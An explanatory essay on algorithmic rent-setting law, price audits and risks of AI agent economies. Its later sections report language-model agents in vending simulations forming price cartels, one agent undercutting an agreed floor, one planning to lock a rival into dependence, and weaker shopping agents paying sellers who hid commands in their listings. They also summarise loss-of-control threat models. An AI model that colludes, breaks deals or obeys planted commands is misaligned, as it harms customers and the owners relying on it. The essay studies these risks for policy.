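New Jersey bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects or processes competitors' nonpublic leasing information, according to Day Pitney's *New Jersey Enacts FAIR Act to Prohibit Algorithmic Rent-Setting Practices* (2026). The law also prohibits "parallel pricing coordination", as Greenberg Traurig's *New Jersey Enacts Algorithmic Rent-Setting Law* (2026) notes. A 2024 New Jersey bill used a similar phrase, "consciously parallel pricing coordination", for conduct by two or more landlords. Read broadly, such a ban could apply to landlords whose separate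 programs follow each other's advertised rents. But a court might decide that "coordination" requires some understanding between the landlords.

### Whether harm without agreement is lawful

Many lawyers and economists believe that separate pricing programs expose a gap in Section 1. Their argument has four premises:

1. Section 1 applies only to agreements.
2. Sellers do not agree merely by watching and responding to each other's prices.
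3. Separate programs can reach supracompetitive prices by doing nothing more than this.
4. The programs' owners need not communicate or make any commitment to one another.

If all four are true, customers can pay collusive prices without anyone violating Section 1.

Other laws cover some conduct by a single firm. Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans monopolisation, but two equal sellers may each be too small to count as a monopolist. The FTC can also challenge unfair methods of competition, as it has done with Amazon's Project Nessie. Customers can't sue under that law, so the FTC would have to bring each case.

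The claim that watching and responding is not agreement has been controversial since long before pricing software existed. In 1969 the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that a seller who raises its price makes a kind of offer, which its rivals accept by following. Donald Turner had already objected to such views in 1962, on the grounds that a court could hardly order a firm to ignore how its rivals would react, because any sensible firm takes this into account. Posner later became a judge, and in a 2015 case about text-message prices he accepted that tacit collusion was not illegal.

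Turner's objection is weaker for software. A court could order a company to remove rivals' prices from its program and then check the code, which it could not do with a manager's thoughts. This is a good reason to consider changing the law, but it doesn't make parallel conduct an agreement under current law.

The evidence that separate programs can reach high prices comes mainly from simulations, including those with Q-learning programs and language models. There is less evidence from real markets. Margins rose at German petrol stations that adopted pricing software, but many of those stations may have bought it from the same developer. Nobody has yet shown that programs from unrelated suppliers learned to collude in a real market, so we don't know how much the gap in the law costs customers, even if the gap itself may be clear.

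Owners may also know more than the argument assumes. A seller might notice that its program never undercuts a rival, work out why, and leave it running. That still isn't a commitment between competitors. The Third Circuit borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the FTC: if it would be wrong for a man named Bob to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, it is probably wrong for an algorithm to do so. The court's reasoning relied on a shared program and an alleged exchange of confidential data, so it does not easily extend to two separate programs that watch public prices and have no such go-between.

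### Banning algorithms or auditing prices

Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law ban certain pricing algorithms. Competition law focuses on what sellers say to each other because nobody can inspect a manager's mind for a plan to punish undercutting. A program is easier to inspect, since an authority can run it and see how it responds. Harrington suggested letting learning programs compete in simulated markets and looking for features that the programs have when prices end up high but not when prices end up competitive. Using a program with those features would be illegal, whether or not the sellers had agreed.

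Punishment is hard to distinguish from competition. A badly written ban could outlaw a program that follows a rival's price cut only because that is its most profitable response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that forcing a price cut does not reliably show whether a program is punishing its rival or competing with it.

Jason Hartline and his co-authors instead propose the audit mentioned earlier, which uses data on a seller's prices and sales to estimate its regret, the profit it passed up. In the earlier market with a competitive price of $40, when both sellers charge $80, each earns $19,200 a round but could earn $25,600 by undercutting the other. Each seller's regret is therefore $6,400, a third of its profit. A seller with this regret would fail the audit whether it had joined a conspiracy, stopped experimenting too early or followed a shared program's advice.

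The result depends heavily on the seller's costs. If each item cost $53.33 to supply instead of nothing, $80 would be the competitive price and the regret would be zero. A seller could therefore try to pass the audit by exaggerating its costs. The auditor also needs to know how many customers a lower price would have attracted, which is hard to estimate if the seller never tried one. When a slow seller charges $45.71 against a fast rival's $41.90, its regret is only about $230 a round, or 1.6% of its profit. An audit that allows for small mistakes could pass both sellers even though they charge more than $40.

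Turner's objection also applies to the audit. A seller may refuse to undercut because it correctly expects its rival to follow within the hour, and the audit would fail it for this. Legislators could require companies that use pricing software to pass the audit. Under present law, the audit's result would be more useful as a plus factor, because it measures how far a seller acted against its immediate interest. The Third Circuit had to rely on occupancy graphs and "common sense" to judge that.

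Brown and MacKay's work suggests a third approach, limiting how often programs can change prices or stopping them from reacting to rivals' prices. A regulator could enforce such a rule without proving punishment or estimating costs. But the rule would also prevent some price cuts, like those Musolff found when merchants on Amazon began using repricing tools. Limits on repricing would therefore make the most sense in markets with few sellers, where resetting strategies later pushed prices back up.

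## Do these episodes carry over to economies of AI agents?

Language-model agents can do more than set prices. They can search for products, haggle with suppliers, place orders and run a small shop. Some researchers expect such agents to do much of their business with one another before long, and treat the flash crash as a warning of what could go wrong. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

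1. Agents will pursue narrow goals well.
2. They will respond to one another faster than people can step in.
3. Some patterns of response will harm outsiders.
4. Nobody will be able to see the joint result and stop it.

The conclusion is that economies of AI agents will produce serious harms that no one chose. The claim that these harms will be serious needs separate support, because a harmful pattern could be too rare or too brief to do much damage.

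### Four versions of the argument

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a gradual loss of control. He expects trial and error to make AI systems very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, until these systems steer society more than people's plans do. He adds in the comments that when things start to go wrong, the results may still look acceptable to anyone who checks them, and the underlying problem may be too complicated for people to understand. His median expectation, however, is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

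Andrew Critch puts more emphasis on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, software that advises managers gradually replaces them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, in digital currencies that leave no paper trail for regulators. They sell so many cheap goods that nobody can prove harm to consumers in court. Eventually they use up land, water and air that people need to survive.

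Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves, and both versions end the same way. He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it survives the loss of a participant and does not depend on who carries out which step. In his example, a group is walking to a restaurant, and if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up.

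The fly book's price spiral was not robust in this sense, because one competing seller with a fixed price could have ended it. The reselling of futures during the flash crash was closer to robust, since sixteen high-frequency trading accounts took part and removing any one of them would probably have changed little. Fixing one program is enough to stop a spiral like the book's, but stopping the reselling requires a change in the market's rules. Critch thinks AI will need both kinds of remedy.

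*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures into miscoordination, where agents get in one another's way even though they want the same thing; conflict, where they fight because they want different things; and collusion, where they cooperate at someone else's expense. Collusion complicates the search for remedies, because whatever makes agents better at cooperating may also help them collude. The paper also lists seven risk factors, including selection pressures, network effects and destabilising dynamics.

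Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, draw on the flash crash in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They think a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another, is emerging without anyone having designed it. Their main concern is its permeability, or how much events inside it affect the economy outside. If it is very permeable, a crash among agents could do widespread financial damage.

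Tomašev and colleagues also expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain constantly on their users' behalf. Two assistants might want the same holiday flat, for example, and one might give way in return for a payment. They cite early research in which people with more capable assistants got better deals. This advantage could widen inequality even without a crash or a cartel.

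### How well agents pursue their goals

The AI testing company Andon Labs runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, which gives a language model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending-machine business. According to the technology site TechFeed, the model negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and is scored only on its final bank balance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five runs in February 2026, according to Futurism. By July, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, nearly 40% more.

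Agents did much worse with a real vending kiosk in December 2025, when Anthropic staff and Wall Street Journal reporters put one Claude agent in charge of it and made another its chief executive. The shopkeeper had $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, despite having a second agent above it, according to a summary of Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

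Agents that shop for people have mixed results too. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one. The score for a purchase was

utility = value × fit − price

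Fit is 1 if the order meets every customer request, including amenities such as parking, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. If a meal costs $12 on average, its value is $24, so the right meal at $10 scores $14. A $9 meal from a restaurant without the requested parking scores −$9 because its fit is 0.

When the agents received the three best matches for each request, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash brought the customers' total utility close to the highest possible level. With an ordinary keyword search, total utility fell as the list of results grew. Going from three results to 100 reduced it by about 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

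The agents were supposed to find the lowest price that met every requirement, but they took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. They rarely chose the third. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The first premise was only partly true of the models tested, but it seems to be becoming truer, given the rising vending scores.

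### Fast agents and absent owners

An agent that takes the first acceptable offer rewards speed. Suppose one restaurant sells a meal for $12 and replies in one second, while another sells the same meal for $9 and replies in three. The cheaper restaurant loses the order, and cutting its price further would not help. Bansal and colleagues expect businesses in such a market to spend money on faster replies instead of better food or lower prices.

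Such a race would be an emergent outcome, because each restaurant would have good reason to speed up even though no customer had asked for it, and everyone could end up worse off. But no such race took place in the experiment, where neither the agents nor the market had to adapt to earlier rounds. It measured how often agents picked the first offer, and picking the first offer is harmless when the later ones are no better.

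The outcomes of the vending trials did not depend on speed. A solo run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day, which a shop owner could easily read. The fly book's price changed only once a day and probably climbed for weeks before anyone noticed. The flash crash was different because its final 15 seconds were too short for anyone to understand what was happening and stop it by hand.

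The second premise is therefore more convincing as the claim that agents will act while nobody is watching. Sometimes they will be too fast to watch, but often their owners will have delegated the work to avoid having to watch it. An owner with 1,000 vending machines, each run by its own agent, would have 8,000 to 16,000 messages a day to read.

### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs also holds competitions, called Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three rivals (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) in the February competition to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

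Later models varied in how much they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competitors to start price collusion. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In one case it planned to become a competitor's supplier, "locking him into a dependent relationship".

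In the newest trial, in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and once the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026). If 300 customers a week were split equally between three machines charging $2.15, each machine would make a weekly profit of $65. A machine that won all 300 by charging $2.14 would make $192.

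Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that was its average when it ran a machine alone. The balances do not show how much the cartel cost customers. To measure that, Andon Labs would need to compare the machines' prices with what the same machines charged when their agents could not email one another.

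These agreements would harm customers, as the third premise requires, but they are explicit collusion. Sol asked its rivals to fix a high price rather than reaching one by trial and error. We would not call the result emergent if a shop manager did the same after being told to maximise profit. The trials are better evidence that an agent may choose a harmful method than that harmless methods can cause harm in combination. The earlier pricing experiments are closer to showing the latter, because their agents could not talk to one another. Even there, Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of model can compete or keep prices high, depending on how a seller deploys it.

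### Who could see the whole market

In most of the earlier cases, somebody could see the joint result. Amazon had every price on its marketplace, the futures exchange had every E-Mini order, and RealPage could inspect its own recommendations. Events moved too fast for a person at the exchange to act. Amazon had no check for absurd prices at the time, and RealPage, if the complaints are right, profited from the result.

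Agents that deal with one another directly may have no such company in the middle. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for example, is a shared standard for communication between agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when many people and organisations control the agents, there may be no single party with access to the state of the whole system. In Bansal and colleagues' marketplace, by contrast, every search, offer and payment goes through one central server, so its operator could look for signs of a cartel or a race for speed. Whether the fourth premise holds depends largely on which of these designs people adopt.

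### Crashes that end and prices that last

Share prices recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010 because many investors had a rough idea of what the shares were worth and could profit by buying them cheaply. But a shopper who pays $15 for something that would cost $12 under competition can't profit from the overpricing in a similar way, and a rival seller may not want to undercut.

High prices can last much longer than crashes. The renters' settlements over RealPage's pricing software cover rents from as early as four years before the first lawsuit. The gradual loss of control that Christiano describes is more like this kind of harm than like a crash.

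Carl Shulman, in a comment on Christiano's essay, doubts that such a half-broken state would last. He expects people with fairly well-behaved AI to use it to build better AI and to fix problems such as manipulation by click-maximising websites. If people could no longer do this, he thinks they would go on to lose nearly all control. But people will try to fix a problem only if they recognise it. Economists with detailed data still disagree about how much software raised rents, so a smaller overcharge across thousands of products could easily go unnoticed.

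### Famous failures and ordinary days

A list of well-known disasters can't show how often disasters happen. The fly book's price became famous because it was so unusual. Programs set enormous numbers of prices without incident, and the fund at the centre of the flash crash had made a similar sale within the previous year without causing a crash.

Events that are rare per deal can still be frequent in a large enough economy. Suppose agents make a billion deals a day, and one in ten billion starts a costly spiral. A spiral would then start about every ten days. If each one cost $1 million, the damage would average about a hundredth of a cent per deal. A 1% overcharge on a typical $20 purchase would cost 20 cents, or about 2,000 times as much.

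The fame of a few disasters may therefore make spectacular failures seem more common than they are and draw attention away from small overcharges that could cost more. The cartels in 9 of 12 runs are better evidence than an anecdote because Andon Labs counted the uneventful runs too. But those runs tested only one model in one company's simulations, so we can't infer from them how often agents would collude in ordinary shops.

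### Agents that can foresee the result

Unlike a repricer, a language model can consider where following a rule will lead. If one had been selling the fund's futures in 2010, it might have noticed that the price had fallen 3% in four minutes and stopped selling. It could also have asked its owner whether the sale was still worth making.

Whether foresight helps others depends on what the agent is trying to do. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, the GPT-4 sellers' concern about price wars helped keep prices high. Sol and Fable 5 evidently understood how their plans would affect competitors. Developers can try to train models to care about such effects, and Andon Labs' findings suggest this can partly work. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, which colluded less than its predecessors.

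Opus 4.8 also earned less than they did, which supports Critch's point about competition. A shop owner who compared only bank balances would choose a less scrupulous model. Higher profits do not always require deception, though. In one Arena competition, GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 without lying to suppliers or refusing refunds, although it did take part in price cartels. Training against deception may also not reduce collusion. Anthropic said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Within days of its release, the model had agreed to Sol's price floor.

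An agent that cares about outsiders may still not know enough to protect them. Each of 500 agents might sensibly sell some shares at noon without knowing that the other 499 are about to do the same. Better reasoning helps only if the agents can see what the others are doing, which would also make it easier for them to collude.

### People who chose the goals

If the complaints against RealPage are right, people chose to push rents up. People also set the goal in the vending trials. Judging by the Futurism headline, the models colluded after they were told to maximise profits at all costs. An owner who gives that instruction has little reason to be surprised when an agent breaks a rule that the instruction did not mention.

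This weakens the claim that no one chose the harm, but it also makes some of the harm easier to prevent, because a company can rewrite an instruction and a court can ask why it didn't.

A related objection applies to Critch's story. If each automated company served its shareholders, it would not use up the air they breathe. The story works only if the systems serve their owners badly or the owners keep giving up control. Competition might push owners to give up control. A board that reviews every large contract may lose business to one that lets its software sign immediately, even if both boards would prefer a rule that made everyone slow down. Companies could plausibly lose oversight of contracts this way, but much more would have to happen before humans went extinct, and none of the market episodes provides evidence for those later steps.

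### Many agents, one model

Thousands of shops may rent their agents from the same few AI developers, and those agents would then make many of the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 shops use a model that has a 1% chance each day of misreading some unusual piece of news. If the errors were independent, about ten shops would make the mistake on a typical day. If all the agents read the news in the same way, all 1,000 shops would make the mistake on about one day in 100, and none would on the other days. The average number of errors per day is the same in both cases, but one shop's error is harmless to a market, while 1,000 simultaneous errors could cause a crash.

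Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that such a failure can look like success, because every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion and none raises an alarm. Shared errors also weaken safety checks. Three reviewers that each miss 10% of bad decisions will all miss the same one only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies of one model that miss the same decisions.

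Agents that share a model are similar to landlords who share rent software, in that they may have the same tendencies, such as avoiding price wars. But RealPage allegedly used one landlord's confidential data to advise another, whereas two shops that rent the same language model normally give it separate instructions and separate data.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices in Lee's experiment, so the case for using different models to prevent crashes and shared errors is stronger than the case for using them to prevent collusion. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because its developer can correct a fault for all its users at once. Nobody could do that for the thousands of separate rules that Amazon's sellers had written.

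### What safeguards would have done in the earlier cases

Researchers have proposed several protections for agent markets. The table estimates what four of them would have done in the earlier cases.

| Safeguard | Fly book | Flash crash | High prices from separate programs | Shared rent software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and automatic halts | A ceiling would have stopped the climb | A five-second halt came just before the recovery | No effect on a steady price | No effect on a steady rent |
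| Verified identity | No effect, since both sellers were known | Little effect, since the exchange already recorded accounts | Could help sellers keep a cartel together | No effect, since the landlords were known |
| Liability | Nothing to claim, since apparently nobody bought the book | A reason to supervise large orders | Hard to apply without an agreement | Payments and new rules, but years later |
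| Separated markets | No effect | Less selling of shares, but fewer buyers for futures | No effect once customers pay the price | No effect once tenants pay the rent |

Limits and halts work best against sudden changes. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, recommends automated systems that monitor agents as they work, flag anything unusual, and stop the agent or call a person. Such a system would have caught a $23.7 million book or a mistaken order for $444 billion. It would probably have missed a stable price of $15, because that price doesn't look unusual. Stopping many agents at once can also cause harm, as trading firms' automatic pauses did in 2010.

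Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents verifiable credentials, the digital equivalent of licences or certificates. A marketplace could issue a signed record that a selling agent had completed its past deals, and a buyer's agent could check the signature before trading. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules, or ban trade with unregistered agents. This would mainly help against fraud. In Bansal and colleagues' market, for example, some businesses advertised fake awards or hid commands to the customers' agents in their descriptions. Some of the weaker models sent all their payments to businesses that used hidden commands, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune.

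Reputation could also strengthen cartels. In the July vending trial, pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine, so Sol could break its promise without damaging a public record. If every agent had a trusted record of the agreements it had kept, a promise to hold prices at $2.15 would be more credible. A marketplace could avoid this by certifying agents' deliveries and refunds to customers but not their agreements with competitors.

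Liability, such as Citigroup's fine after the Nordic crash, gives an agent's owner a reason to set limits before anything goes wrong. It is less useful when no single owner did anything unlawful, which may be true when separate programs keep prices high. Emails between agents could make some cases easier by leaving a written record of an agreement, but a court would still have to decide whether that agreement binds the companies that own the agents.

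The most distinctive proposal is to separate agents' markets from the rest of the economy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would spread less easily. The flash crash shows a drawback of separation, because the link that carried the fall from futures to shares also gave sellers of futures access to buyers of shares. A barrier would also do nothing about rents or shop prices, which cause harm only when people outside the agent market pay them.

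Separation is more promising as a way to test agents before they trade with real money. Tomašev and colleagues think high-risk industries may require such tests. Two rounds in a simulated market would have been enough to show the fly book's price rising by 27% each time. Language models are harder to test this way because their prices can depend on which rivals they meet and on instructions that the seller may change after the test.
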